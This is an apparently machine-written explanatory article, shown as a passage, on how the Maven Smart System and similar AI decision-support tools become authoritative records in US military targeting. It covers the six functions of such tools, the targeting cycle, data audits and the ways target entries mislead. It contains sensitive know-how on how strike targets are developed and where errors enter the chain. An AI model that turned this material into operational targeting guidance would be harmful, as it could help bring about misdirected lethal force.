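# AI decision-support tools as systems of record in live military operations, and how operators' expertise feeds back into them

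## What decision-support systems and systems of record are

An AI-enabled decision-support system is software that uses artificial intelligence to gather data and propose assessments or actions to the people who decide. Armed forces already use such software in combat. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites Delta in Ukraine, Gospel and Lavender in Israel, and the Maven Smart System (MSS) in the United States, built by the data company Palantir. MSS is the best documented of them, and US forces used it at scale in Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. In some headquarters, a decision-support system is now also a system of record, which means it holds the data on targets, forces and orders that staff accept when their sources disagree.

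Before the Maven Smart System (MSS), analysts in American headquarters assembled information about each target by hand from drone video, radar imagery and intercepted signals, which arrived in incompatible formats. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that analysts sometimes used paper printouts from terminals in different places. In his *Written Statement for the Record* to a House subcommittee, Cameron Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described slides, fragmented systems and analysts "swiveling between eight disconnected screens". Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran the Maven project, estimated from experience that 97 per cent of working time went on gathering data and 3 per cent on analysing it.

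With MSS, the staff shares one map. *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* describes how, in one Army headquarters, algorithms search the image from a satellite pass for launchers, towed guns and radars, and the detections appear on a live layer that the whole staff can see. An operator (a service member or analyst who uses the tool in operations) clicks on a detection, moves it into a workflow, compares the forces that could strike it by distance, fuel and time, and sends the chosen option onward from the same screen. Stanley demonstrated those steps in public in March 2026. In DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026), a former senior defence official dismissed the video of the demonstration as an "extended Palantir commercial". The contrast between work before and after MSS rests largely on the word of people who built or bought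 the system.

### The six functions

Computer-based decision support for commanders dates to the 1970s, when it relied on elaborate decision trees (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026, *Stop Saying "AI"*). This older kind of software follows fixed rules, such as a formula that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, and the same numbers always produce the same answer (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024, *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*). Machine learning replaces the hand-written rules with patterns that the software extracts from large volumes of data. The software can then do things nobody wrote rules for, such as spotting a tank in a video feed or drafting a briefing, but it is much harder to inspect how it gets from input to output.

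The literature has no single clean definition of the AI-enabled kind. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco define it by six functions and expect a system of this kind to perform all of them:

- Ingest: the tool takes in data of many kinds and connects it in one continuously updated knowledge base. Sensor reports, unit positions, weather and military chat can all go in.
- Generate: it produces information for a particular user's job. An officer who directs artillery for a corps gets likely threats, their priority and the units best placed to engage them.
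- Enable: users build their own displays and workflows. A staff can set up approval steps to run side by side or strictly one after another.
- Automate: it carries out routine steps that follow a decision. Once a human approves, MSS transfers the target information and the fire order to the artillery unit.
- Share: it gives other authorised users the same knowledge base, in whole or part, and can filter what an ally sees by classification.
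- Interface: it exchanges data directly with existing systems. The Army's version of MSS reads the status of artillery units from the service's fire-control software, so nobody has to retype it.

Every function on the list either adds to the knowledge base or draws on it. The paper describes a loop: more data makes more sophisticated AI tools useful, those tools make the data easier to work with, and users then want to connect more sources. This loop helps to explain how software that a headquarters adopts for its recommendations ends up as the place where it keeps its data. It also explains what holds such projects back. In the two processes the paper examines, ammunition resupply and the planning of air strikes, the main obstacle was getting at data that individual units keep in slides and self-designed spreadsheets, rather than writing software.

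One weakness of the list as a definition is that it fits MSS best, because its authors used MSS as their baseline. Wood and colleagues also count a far narrower product, the face-recognition system that Clearview AI offered to Ukraine, as decision support. Nadibaidze and colleagues sort systems by their output, which may be a description, a prediction or a recommendation, and note that one system can produce more than one of these. For example, MSS produces a description when it draws a box round a vehicle in a video feed, and a recommendation when it ranks the aircraft that could strike the vehicle.

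### The difference from an autonomous weapon

Once a person activates it, an autonomous weapon selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. A decision-support tool only proposes targets, which a person then selects, authorises or vetoes. Palantir says its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to a Reuters story that Newsmax ran as *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026).

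In practice, a single approval can be all that separates the two, since MSS passes the order to the guns as soon as a person approves it. The difference then depends on what that approval involves. Nadibaidze and colleagues warn that a human "in the loop" does not guarantee any particular quality of judgement, and they use the word "support" reluctantly because it implies that the software helps. Wood and colleagues want people to discuss each type of system separately, because an objection to one will not always apply to another. That seems right here, since a decision-support tool does harm when a person accepts a bad proposal, and the useful questions about it therefore concern the data, the habits of the staff and the time they have.

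### System of record, program of record, system of records

William Inmon's 2005 textbook on data warehouses defines a system of record as the single, definitive source of operational data (excerpted in SQL Troubles' *Data Management*, 2017). In Inmon's example, a data element has the value 25 in one database and 45 in the system of record. The 25 is incorrect by definition, and someone must reconcile it.

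A system of record is authoritative because an organisation has decided to treat it as final, which doesn't guarantee that its values match the world. Suppose a briefing slide shows a bridge as standing, but the bridge's entry in the record (the item holding its attributes, sources and dates) shows it as destroyed. The staff will change the slide to match the record. If the bridge is in fact standing, they will have replaced accurate information with an error.

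The Pentagon's nearest equivalent to a system of record is the "authoritative data source", a status that a source gains through formal designation. Instruction 8320.07 requires the department to designate such sources, record them in a registry, and use them as far as possible (DoD, 2015).

Kosinski, in *System of record vs. source of truth*, a page from IBM, reserves "system of record" for the authoritative source in one domain and uses "source of truth" for a system that combines data from several. By these definitions, MSS is a mixture of the two. At Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, it aggregated data from 179 separate sources in 2024, according to reporting that CSIS cites. It can also be the original record for information that staff create in it, such as a target's status or a damage assessment. Stanley called a different Pentagon system, the War Data Platform,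 the "single source of truth" for warfighting and intelligence.

A program of record, unlike a system of record, is a US defence program with its own approved budget line and multi-year funding. Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered in a memo of 9 March 2026 that MSS become one by the end of September. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that he named stable funding and resourcing as the benefit. This is the status that official documents confer on MSS. "System of record" describes how people use it, and fits some users better than others. The Marine Corps requires its units to file situation reports through an app inside MSS, DefenseScoop reported, so those reports are kept there. But a spokesperson for Transportation Command, which moves US forces around the world, called MSS one of several tools the command uses.

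In the US Privacy Act of 1974, the similar term "system of records", with a final s, means a group of records from which a federal agency retrieves information by a person's name or other personal identifier. The term concerns individuals' privacy and has no bearing on which database is authoritative when records conflict.

### The targeting cycle

The record matters most in the targeting cycle, the staff process that runs from a commander's aims through choosing and striking targets to assessing the result. The version for aircraft, which US doctrine calls the joint air tasking cycle, has six stages. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco set out its notional timetable, counted back from the start of the day on which the aircraft fly:

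| Stage | Hours before execution | What the staff produces |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives and guidance | 72 to 60 | A directive that turns the commander's aims into direction for air operations |
| Target development and nomination | 60 to 36 | One prioritised list of targets |
| Weaponeering and allocation | 48 to 18 | A match of weapons and aircraft to targets, then a master attack plan |
| Production of orders | 18 to 12 | The air tasking order for a 24-hour day, with procedures and airspace rules |
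| Execution | 0, for 24 hours | The flights themselves, with changes as events require |
| Assessment | During and after | Mission reports and battle damage assessment, the judgement of what a strike hit and with what effect |

The timetable covers deliberate targets, those the staff can plan for in advance. A separate, faster process covers targets that turn up unexpectedly, but it can handle only a few because few aircraft wait on alert. Artillery follows a similar but simpler sequence. Soldiers find and identify possible targets, locate them, filter out those that are not both lawful and valid, rank the rest, assign them to units and fire.

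Assessment feeds the next target list, so an entry that wrongly shows a target as destroyed can keep that target off the list. Staff have long relied on poor records for this work. They built most of the recent target lists in Excel and PowerPoint, and the copies at different commands were notoriously hard to keep consistent. The Theater Battle Management Core System had for decades been the Air Force's program of record for producing the air tasking order, but having an approved budget line had not brought the working data into one place.

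### A short history of Maven

Project Maven began in April 2017, when Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work set up a team to apply AI to drone video, which analysts were working sixteen-hour days to watch. By the end of that year its algorithms supported US operations against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. Google, an early partner, let its contract lapse after employees protested in 2018, and Palantir replaced it. MSS grew out of the project as command software and took shape at the XVIII Airborne Corps, an Army formation for rapid deployments. The corps' first experiment, in August 2020, did not go especially well, but by 2022 MSS was central to its targeting. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, reports that in exercises the corps could match the most efficient US targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people, whereas that cell had used more than 2,000 in wartime.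 By early 2026 every US combatant command, a headquarters that runs operations in a region or for a function such as transport, had licences for MSS. The number of users rose from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 by September, a senior Pentagon official told the DefenseTalks conference (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). That growth came after a campaign in which, according to Stanley, the system helped to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. Stanley also told Defense One that MSS had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (*Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, 2026), and the Pentagon is extending it to logistics, readiness and budget data.

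### Three kinds of feedback

Operators know things that the tool does not contain, and their knowledge can enter it by three routes that are easy to confuse because "feedback" can refer to any of them.

One is correcting an entry, as when an analyst sees that the software has labelled a bus as a missile launcher and rejects the label. MSS has a function for this kind of human validation. Colleagues who open the entry afterwards see the corrected version. The correction doesn't change the model that produced the label, so the model may make the same mistake on the next image.

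Changing the software alters what the tool does with its entries. A change might add a map layer, reorder the approval steps or link the tool to another system. Operators can make some of these changes themselves, since designing displays and workflows is one of the six functions, but larger ones need developers. At the XVIII Airborne Corps, operators and developers worked in 90-day cycles of development, testing, feedback and production, which the corps timed to coincide with its exercises. A software change affects everyone who uses the new version, including people who never saw the problem that prompted it.

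Retraining a model means fitting it again to new or corrected examples so that its future output changes. According to Nadibaidze and colleagues, Maven's early plans already assumed constant retraining on better data. The analyst's click on the bus changes the model only if someone stores the correction in a usable form, selects it for training, tests the resulting model and releases it. Probasco recounts that soldiers noticed an algorithm performing worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers until it did better across different conditions. Drift, the loss of accuracy as the world departs from the training data, is the standard reason to retrain, but her anecdote does not make clear whether the developers retrained this model or adjusted the software around it.

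It is often just as hard to tell what kind of feedback officials are praising. According to Harper, Stanley said in September 2026 that people in the operational community take the process and "reconstruct it". This describes people changing how they work, and perhaps the software too, but it isn't evidence that any model learned from the war.

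## How a command tool becomes the authoritative record

Where staff at American headquarters treat MSS as the authoritative record of targets and forces, they came to do so gradually, and no public order requires it. MSS first copies data from older systems. Staff begin to work from the copy, then record their own decisions in it, and eventually someone switches the older system off or keeps it running only to supply data to MSS. Each step saves labour but also removes a point where someone might have noticed a mistake.

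### Copying from older systems

At first, the tool only reads data from other systems. Suppose a logistics database records the number of missiles at a depot. The tool copies that number at intervals and shows it on a map beside the units that need the missiles, so a planner can see both on one screen instead of two. The planner loses little by using the map, because anyone who doubts the number can still check the database. The weakness is that if the connection fails, the number on the map becomes outdated but looks the same.

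Auditors have examined how well the Pentagon manages such connections in a different system, Advana, a department-wide data repository that officials are now rebuilding as the War Data Platform. In May 2025 it held about 65.7 petabytes from 437 source systems. The Department of War Inspector General's *Audit of Interface Controls Over the DoW's Advancing Analytics Repository* (2026) covers the 387 that carry non-financial data. (The administration now calls the Department of Defense the Department of War.) The CDAO had no data-sharing agreement for 78 of those systems. Such an agreement sets out who must make sure the data arrives accurate and complete. The office also ran no general validation checks to catch values in the wrong format or outside the acceptable range, and it did not automatically tell the owner of a source system when a transfer failed.

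The auditors looked closely at three systems, including the Global Decision Support System, which had sent data to Advana for almost three years before anyone signed an agreement. Users of the three systems had created their own checks because the platform had none. The auditors found missing safeguards but did not test whether the data in Advana was accurate. They also did not examine MSS, but it relies on the same sort of connection to bring in data from its own sources.

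### Working from the copy

European Command, the US headquarters for Europe, moved its staff's daily work into the tool. Quinn, Sickler and Wiltse (2025), who served there, wrote in *Modernizing Military Decision-Making* that combatant commands still relied heavily on hard-copy reports, PowerPoint briefings, emails and phone calls for critical updates. Their headquarters moved to what they call a decision advantage environment, which it built mainly on MSS.

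They wanted Maven to support larger decisions as well as faster strikes. A decision to hit one target depends on a handful of conditions, such as legal approval and a suitable munition. Committing a reserve force can depend on hundreds of interrelated conditions, which no staff can keep current on slides. With shared software, everyone works from the same version, and other headquarters can use it too. In spring 2024, by their account, no two combatant commands shared a capable platform across their separate networks, but a year later ten of the eleven commands had Maven.

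With a shared dashboard, the staff loses the second account of the data that it used to produce when preparing slides. During Operation Epic Fury, data from Transportation Command appeared on the dashboard of Central Command's commander through shared links instead of slides and email, according to The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* (2026), which relays a DefenseScoop interview with the transport command's chief data and AI officer. A link is faster than a slide and stays current, but the person preparing the slide might have noticed that a tonnage looked wrong. There are no public figures on how often anyone caught an error this way, so the size of the loss is a guess.

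### Writing decisions into it

Once staff approve targets, file reports or record damage in the tool, it holds the original, and other systems take their copies from it.

The Marine Corps has replaced its manual process for situation reports with an application inside Maven, Terrill reported in Military Times. Units regularly send these reports upward to say where they are and what is happening to them. A report now arrives at the next headquarters as data, so nobody there has to retype it. The manual process also produced a separate document that a reader could check against the shared map if in doubt. Now the report and the map come from the same source. If someone overwrites an entry by mistake, the staff can recover the earlier version only if the software has kept it.

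A service cannot retire its old report until everyone who has to report can log in to the new system. According to the U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Corps partners with Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2025), a September 2025 contract gave all Marines access to MSS. Terrill writes that in practice the licence covered only certain commands, and only on SIPRNet, the military's network for secret material. About 5,500 Marines used the system in the month before a training summit in August 2026. Vincent (2026) reported in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* that a wider licence opened accounts from 1 October 2026 to authorised personnel at every echelon, on each network they may use. The Corps also told commands to name someone to lead the work.

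Recording decisions in the tool also changes what kind of tool it is. In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026), a former senior defence official distinguished a platform for sharing intelligence and an operational picture from a command-and-control platform, calling them "two fundamentally different things". The official worried that the military might start "doing targeting off of it" instead of using the platform to come up with targets for people to review.

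The distinction is useful because errors in the two tools have different effects. Someone misled by an error in a picture may still check before giving an order through another channel, but a command platform sends the order from the same screen that shows the error. The official said this could happen once MSS became a program of record, but some headquarters were already using it for command. The XVIII Airborne Corps was sending fire orders to its guns through MSS well before the memo. The Marine Corps called MSS a command-and-control platform in its 2025 announcement. Stanley's statement to Congress described European Command's environment as turning MSS into a command-and-control capability "to replace the legacy Common Operations Picture". None of this removes human approval, as the official seemed to fear, but the person approving a strike reads about the target in the same software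 that will carry the order.

### Switching off the older system

Stanley said that MSS had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems, but the Defense One account of his remarks named none of them. In his public demonstration he described something milder. According to DefenseScoop, he said that decision-makers used to look at eight or nine systems every day and that MSS fuses them into one display. The two remarks may well be about the same systems, but the difference between replacing and fusing them matters. A system whose data MSS fuses may still be running, with its own database and staff, so an analyst who doubts the MSS display could check it against the original, which would be impossible if the system had been switched off. Stanley also did not tell Congress whether European Command's older picture still runs anywhere.

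An older system that feeds MSS remains a second source only while the data flows one way. Stanley's statement lists two-way sharing for GATES and TRAC2ES, older systems that handle air cargo and the evacuation of patients. With a two-way connection, when a clerk changes a flight's arrival time in one system, it changes in the other too, even if the new time is wrong. An officer who then checks MSS against the older system will find that they agree, but this doesn't show that the time is correct, because both systems hold the same clerk's entry.

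The clearest recent case of outright replacement involves another Palantir product. On 17 September 2026, the Army announced a $48.1 million award for software to replace nine older ammunition-management systems, after a six-week competition, according to Observer's *Alex Karp, Palmer Luckey and the Pentagon’s New Defense-Tech Order* (2026). Disagreements among nine systems make ammunition harder to count, but they also expose wrong counts. The Army can reasonably prefer one good count to nine bad ones, but staff then have to look for errors that those disagreements used to reveal, by regularly comparing the stock in the depot with the software's record.

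### The War Data Platform and the question of precedence

MSS is not the only Pentagon system that could be considered the authoritative record. The Deputy Secretary's memo of 9 January 2026, *Transforming Advana to Accelerate Artificial Intelligence and Enhance Auditability* (Department of War, 2026), split Advana into three programs. One keeps the financial data and supports the department's effort to pass an audit. Another reviews the remaining applications and moves or retires them. The third, the War Data Platform, continues Advana's core layer, which brings data in and gives other software a standard way to access it. Andrew Mapes of the CDAO explained the split by saying that Advana had collected many tools that may not have served the whole department, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026).

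Broadly, the War Data Platform supplies data and operators use it in MSS, but MSS also takes in its own feeds and holds what staff write into it. Officials describe the War Data Platform's scope inconsistently. Stanley called it the "single source of truth" for warfighting and intelligence, and said that the older Advana environment would continue to support finance. *Demystifying GenAI.mil for Standards Research* (August 2026), a set of slides from the Defense Standardization Program, uses the same phrase for a platform that covers logistics, finance, personnel and readiness.

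Suppose the War Data Platform shows 40 missiles at a depot and MSS shows 25, because an officer updated the MSS entry after last night's firing. The January memo has no rule for which number to use when the two systems conflict. The War Data Platform has the stronger formal claim. Besides Stanley's phrase, it inherits a designation from Advana, which a Deputy Secretary's 2021 memo named the department's single authoritative data platform, as quoted in the unofficial *Platform Guide*. Actual use favors MSS, though. The Inspector General found only limited examples of senior leaders who routinely used Advana's non-financial data, whereas Stanley told Congress that MSS serves everyone from forward-deployed operators to the President. A planner in the middle of an operation will most likely trust the MSS screen that is already open, which in this example shows the correct count.

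MSS would not always be right. If the officer had mistyped the number, or if MSS had missed a delivery that the depot recorded, the 40 would be closer to the true count. The sensible rule is that the system where a fact is first entered should settle disputes about it, so the depot's system would govern deliveries and MSS would govern the status of a target. The Pentagon's instruction on authoritative sources allows for this. Someone then has to write down, for each feed, who is responsible for which data, and the natural place is the data-sharing agreement. The Inspector General recommended that the CDAO sign the 78 missing agreements immediately. The official who responded for the CDAO disagreed and said that the office would write agreements only where data-sharing requirements were nonstandard. When the audit came out, ten of its twelve recommendations were unresolved. One was to show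 users a banner, wherever the office had not put controls in place, warning that the data may be inaccurate or incomplete.

In August, DefenseScoop (2026) reported that people familiar with the contract to build the platform's core were uneasy about how little the CDAO had disclosed of its vision for the integration. A former senior official called the choice of a traditional consultancy "more than risky". The Pentagon answered that more than 50 companies had been eligible to compete and that the process was fair.

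### The memo of 9 March 2026

While staff were making MSS a record through use, Deputy Secretary Feinberg set out to make it permanent administratively. His four-page memo of 9 March contains almost two dozen instructions. MSS was to get its own budget line and a place in the Future Years Defense Program, which sets out the department's resources over five years. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery, was to hand oversight to the CDAO within 30 days. The research and engineering directorate, to which the CDAO belongs, was to replace the NGA as authorizing official, the office that accepts a system's security risks and permits it to run on military networks. The Army was to handle the contracts. All of this was due by 30 September 2026, the end of the fiscal year.

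There was already a program of record called Maven. Palantir said in 2024 that Project Maven had become one the year before, when it moved to the NGA. *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says* (Demarest, 2022) cites an official who said Congress had held up that transition. CSIS explains that Project Maven covers many AI efforts, including the models that recognise targets in imagery, while MSS is the software that displays their output along with much else. Katrina Manson, who wrote a book on Project Maven, told DefenseScoop that in theory the memo leaves the NGA's part unchanged, though she meant to check. If she is right, the NGA is still responsible for the models that label an object as a launcher, while another agency is now responsible for the record that stores the label.

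Feinberg also asked for a plan to speed up Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, or CJADC2, the Pentagon's long-running effort to link every sensor, weapon and commander. The plan was to include the option of a single program office that could become the permanent home of MSS.

The sums in circulation measure different things, and most are ceilings on what the government may order:

| Date | Amount | What the figure is |
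|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Up to $480 million | A five-year contract with Palantir, at first for five combatant commands |
| May 2025 | Nearly $1.3 billion | The raised ceiling of that contract, through 2029 |
| July 2025 | Up to $10 billion | A ten-year Army agreement that merged 75 Palantir contracts and that other defence agencies can also use |
| Budget request for fiscal 2027 | More than $1.5 billion | Money the Pentagon asked Congress for in order to widen access to MSS |

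The Army says its $10 billion figure does not commit it to anything specific, according to Observer. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026) gives a figure of $13 billion, which is not the value of any Maven contract. The closest number in the article is the $13.4 billion for all AI and autonomy in the fiscal 2026 defence budget.

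User counts need similar care. Tom's Hardware gave more than 20,000 active users in March 2026, far below the 50,000 that a Pentagon official later gave for January. Stanley was still saying "over 50 thousand" in May. None of them defined a user, and an account opened for a training course is poor evidence that a headquarters relies on the record. Stanley also said that hundreds of people work in the system at the same time, which is a far smaller figure but a better measure of daily use.

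### The September deadline

No public announcement has confirmed that MSS became a program of record by 30 September. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) reports that in August the department appointed Colonel Molly Solsbury, a former intelligence brigade commander, to direct the MSS program. It also quotes a Pentagon official as saying that the department "is continuing to evaluate programmatic options". That statement is odd a few weeks before the deadline, but it may refer to another idea officials had floated, an office that would merge MSS with a second CDAO effort, Edge Data Mesh, into a new program of record. On 22 September Harper still described the change as one Feinberg had ordered. Vincent's article of 20 October covers the new Marine licence and does not mention MSS becoming a program of record.

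Feinberg had left room for delay by allowing the research and engineering directorate to adjust the timetable if any task threatened to disrupt the delivery of MSS to the forces. The Pentagon can write MSS into its own five-year plan whenever it likes, but the $1.5 billion budget line depends on Congress and was still a request in November 2026. The government was then running on a stopgap funding law that expired on 11 December, and one analyst expected the year's defence appropriations to slip to early 2027, according to Banner and Backbone's newsletter *This Week in Palantalk*.

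### What the status gives and what it may cost

Probasco told DefenseScoop that MSS didn't strictly need program-of-record status, but the armed services needed it to have that status because they don't take on training, maintenance and staffing for a system until they see that it is a program of record. She attributed the lack of formal training on MSS and a shortage of computing power to the missing status. In his memo, Feinberg also promised clear accountability and rigorous testing. Northern Command, which defends the homeland, told DefenseScoop that it welcomed the stability and expected no disruption.

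Probasco's objection comes from the same history. She said MSS grew as fast as it did because it had very little structure, and she doubts it would have done so if it had been a program of record from the start. She now wonders whether the status will "squash the innovation" that made people want MSS. Stanley's testimony to Congress gives her some support. His office was preparing MSS to become a program of record, but he said that traditional programs of record are built for scale, not speed, and that in the past they often delivered tools that were obsolete on arrival.

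The former senior official worried that if Palantir makes MSS the one command platform that all others plug into, that "would lock them in for a decade". But the official favoured the proposals, including a single accountable manager, and thought everything would depend on how the Pentagon carried them out. Manson pointed out that the expansion was under way before the memo.

Her point suggests that the budget line is the lesser part of lock-in. Congress can cut it, but leaving a system is harder once staff have written two years of targets and reports into it and what it replaced has been switched off. The Marine Corps describes MSS as a government-owned platform that holds data belonging to the Defense Department. But Stanley said at the Billington CyberSecurity Summit in Washington that he would rather pay for a licence than own software, Defense One reported. The links and approval steps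 that give an entry its meaning are in the software, so the department could keep its data and still lose them.

Probasco's training argument for the status looks strong, since 100,000 users without formal courses will interpret entries in many different ways. The accountability argument is harder to judge because people outside the department cannot see whether clear lines of responsibility now exist. The Pentagon declined to say how the transition was going, citing operational security, and most of the eleven combatant commands either referred DefenseScoop's questions to the Pentagon or had little to add.

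### NATO's version

NATO acquired its own version of MSS in March 2025 and has been more open about its progress. Janes (2026) reports that the system reached full operational capability on 22 June 2026, having met the requirements of Allied Command Operations, the alliance's military headquarters, and gained full accreditation for classified networks. Colonel Arnel David, who directs NATO's Maven task force, said this authorises it for everything, including missions as well as exercises. By then, staff were running more than 50 applications in it.

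NATO's milestone is a judgement that the system works for its users and is secure enough to run. Feinberg's memo covers who pays for MSS, who manages it and who accepts the risk. Neither establishes whose data prevails when records conflict, a question that is harder among allies. Poland signed for its own Maven on 27 November 2026, at an estimated $300 million over five years, and its defence minister said the servers and data would stay with the Polish armed forces, according to a later issue of Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*. The same software will then hold separate American, NATO and Polish records. If two of them place the same enemy battery in different villages, an allied staff will still need an agreed rule for which to believe, even though the software is the same.

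## How data becomes a recommendation, and how errors travel with it

Several kinds of software and several people handle an entry in MSS between a satellite image and an order to fire. Each step builds on the result of the previous one and rarely involves rechecking it, so an early mistake can look like an established fact by the time an officer decides whether to approve a strike.

### From a sensor to an order

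An invented entry illustrates the steps. A satellite photographs an enemy harbour, and the headquarters receives the image with its coordinates and the time of the pass. The time will matter later because the image cannot show anything that happened after the pass.

A computer-vision model, trained on labelled overhead images of military equipment, finds a vehicle beside a long shed. It marks the vehicle with a box, the label "missile launcher" and a confidence score of 0.8. This score means an 80 per cent chance that the label is right only if someone has compared the model's scores with known answers and found that about eight in ten labels with this score are correct. Even a score checked this way can be unreliable when the weather or terrain differs from the training images. The display also needs a cut-off. If the map shows only detections above 0.7, the operator never sees one that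 scored 0.65, and one that scored 0.71 may look just like one that scored 0.99.

Next, the software has to connect the detection to what is already in the record, using an ontology, which is a shared model of the kinds of objects in the record and the relations between them. An ontology for a headquarters might include buildings, vehicles, units and targets. It gives each kind attributes, such as position, function and date of last check, and defines links, so that a shed can be part of a naval base and a launcher can belong to a battery. In Palantir's software, the ontology also covers the actions users may take on an object, such as nominating it as a target. The links let an operator who clicks on the shed see the base, the battery and the friendly units in range, even though the data comes from different source systems.

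Matching a new detection to an existing entry is an inference, usually from position, time and type. If the record already has a launcher 40 metres away, seen two days earlier, the new detection may be the same vehicle or another one. Fixed sites are easier to match because they have identifiers. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps a database of thousands of potential targets, each with a "basic encyclopedia" number and an agency responsible for keeping its information current, according to the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). If the software attaches the launcher to the naval base's number, the launcher becomes evidence about the base.

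An operator who finds the picture convincing nominates the shed and the launcher as a target. Analysts and legal advisers review the nomination. A former senior defence official told the Washington Post that a three-star commander usually approves it, or someone higher up if the target is sensitive.

For a nominated target, the tool proposes and ranks courses of action, each pairing a weapon with a unit that could deliver it. The ranking compares factors such as distance and fuel, but it doesn't check whether the target was identified correctly. If the record lists a school as a shed full of missiles, the tool will recommend the same strike it would for a real missile shed in that location.

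Once an officer approves an option, the order goes out automatically. For artillery, it goes to the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS), the Army's software for directing its guns and rocket launchers, which passes the mission to a firing unit. Aircraft and naval cruise missiles get their orders through other systems. A fire order carries a location, a short description of the target and instructions for the attack. It has no place to record any dispute between analysts over what was in the shed, so the gun crew has little chance of catching a misidentified target.

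After the strike, battle damage assessment goes back into the entry. Cohen's July 2026 CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, describes three stages of assessment. The early stages establish, among other things, whether the strike hit and damaged its intended target. In the third, analysts, typically from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence to judge what happened and how it affected the mission. An assessment that only compares the crater with the aim point can record a success even when the aim point was on the wrong building.

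### Which software does what

Much of the chain is the kind of software that banks and airlines have used for decades, although news reports often call all of it "AI". The parts of the chain also fail in different ways.

| Software | Its work in the chain | A typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | Finds and labels objects in images, and can compare images from different dates | Labels a bus as a launcher |
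| Language model | Searches and summarises reports | Drops a caveat, or adds a detail that no report contains |
| Optimisation | Ranks pairings of weapons and targets | Finds an excellent plan for striking the wrong place |
| Ordinary database software | Stores, links, sorts and sends entries | Displays an old value with no sign of its age |

Language models have a smaller part than the public argument might suggest. Albergotti (2026) reports in the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that models such as Anthropic's Claude quickly scan and summarise relevant documents in MSS. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with MSS and other software to identify points of interest. This work is still influential, because an analyst with 200 reports and a one-page summary will often read the summary instead,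 and nothing in it will show that a caveat was left out.

Officials rarely make clear which part of the system they mean. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on MSS to identify top-priority targets in Iran and to help choose the weapons. The Washington Post reported that Maven suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Both descriptions would fit a vision model that found an unknown launcher. They would also fit a database that sorted a list of buildings compiled by analysts ten years earlier, which requires no machine learning.

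For fixed sites, the recommendation more likely comes from a sorted list. Albergotti reports that the military uses AI mostly for unknown or moving targets, whereas known bases come from a list that the United States has built up over decades and that Central Command (CENTCOM) maintains. No model may have judged what the building was. AI can still affect the outcome by speeding up the work around that judgement, so that staff get through far more of the list in a day than the people who compiled it expected.

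### Four ways an entry can mislead

A wrong entry is false from the moment it is recorded. For example, someone may type a 3 for an 8 in the coordinates, or a model may label a water tank as a fuel store. Such an entry can look normal, with every field filled in, so the way to catch it is to compare it with evidence from a source other than the person or model that produced it.

Checking an outdated entry against its original source falsely reassures an analyst, because the entry was once correct. The 2013 photograph does show a military compound. Only newer information can reveal the problem, and an analyst with thousands of other entries to check needs a reason to seek it out for this one.

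Merging happens when one entry covers two objects. The matching software may treat two launchers as one that has moved. The staff may then destroy one launcher and close the entry while the other is still there. Merged entries are hard to spot because they combine the evidence about both objects and so look unusually well supported. A similar fault arises without software when a compound has a single number and one of its buildings changes hands. The entry should then become two, but it stays as one until somebody notices.

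Feldstein, a former State Department official at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor (2026), for the Newsweek article *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that a flaw in the software's design can cause outsized problems because the software does so much of the work of combining intelligence into recommendations. For example, an analyst who confuses two buildings makes one error, but software that matches records over too large a distance merges neighbouring buildings throughout the theatre.

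Sometimes an entry is correct but the person who needs it never sees it. It may be on another network, in a tool not connected to the main record, or hidden by a filter. More accurate data does not solve this problem. The user also has no way to notice it, because the map looks the same when there is no hospital as when the hospital layer failed to load.

### How an inference turns into a fact

Provenance is a value's history: its source, its date, and the people or programs that changed it. It often goes missing when one system passes the value to another.

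In the harbour example, an analyst in 2014 saw heavy trucks at the shed and wrote that it "probably" held missiles. In the database, the analyst chose "missile storage" from a menu of building functions that has no option for "probably". Years later, a language model summarises the site as a missile storage facility, the ranking software assigns it the priority of a missile storage facility, and a planner reads the summary and the priority. The analyst's original sentence may still exist in a report, but nobody had to open it.

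Suppose the detection is right with probability 0.8, the match to the correct entry with probability 0.9 and the judgement about the shed's function with probability 0.85. If the errors are independent, the probability that all three are right is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.85, or about 61 per cent. The planner sees a labelled building with no probability attached if each step passes on only its answer. If each step also passes on its own score, the planner may mistake the 0.85 for the reliability of the whole result.

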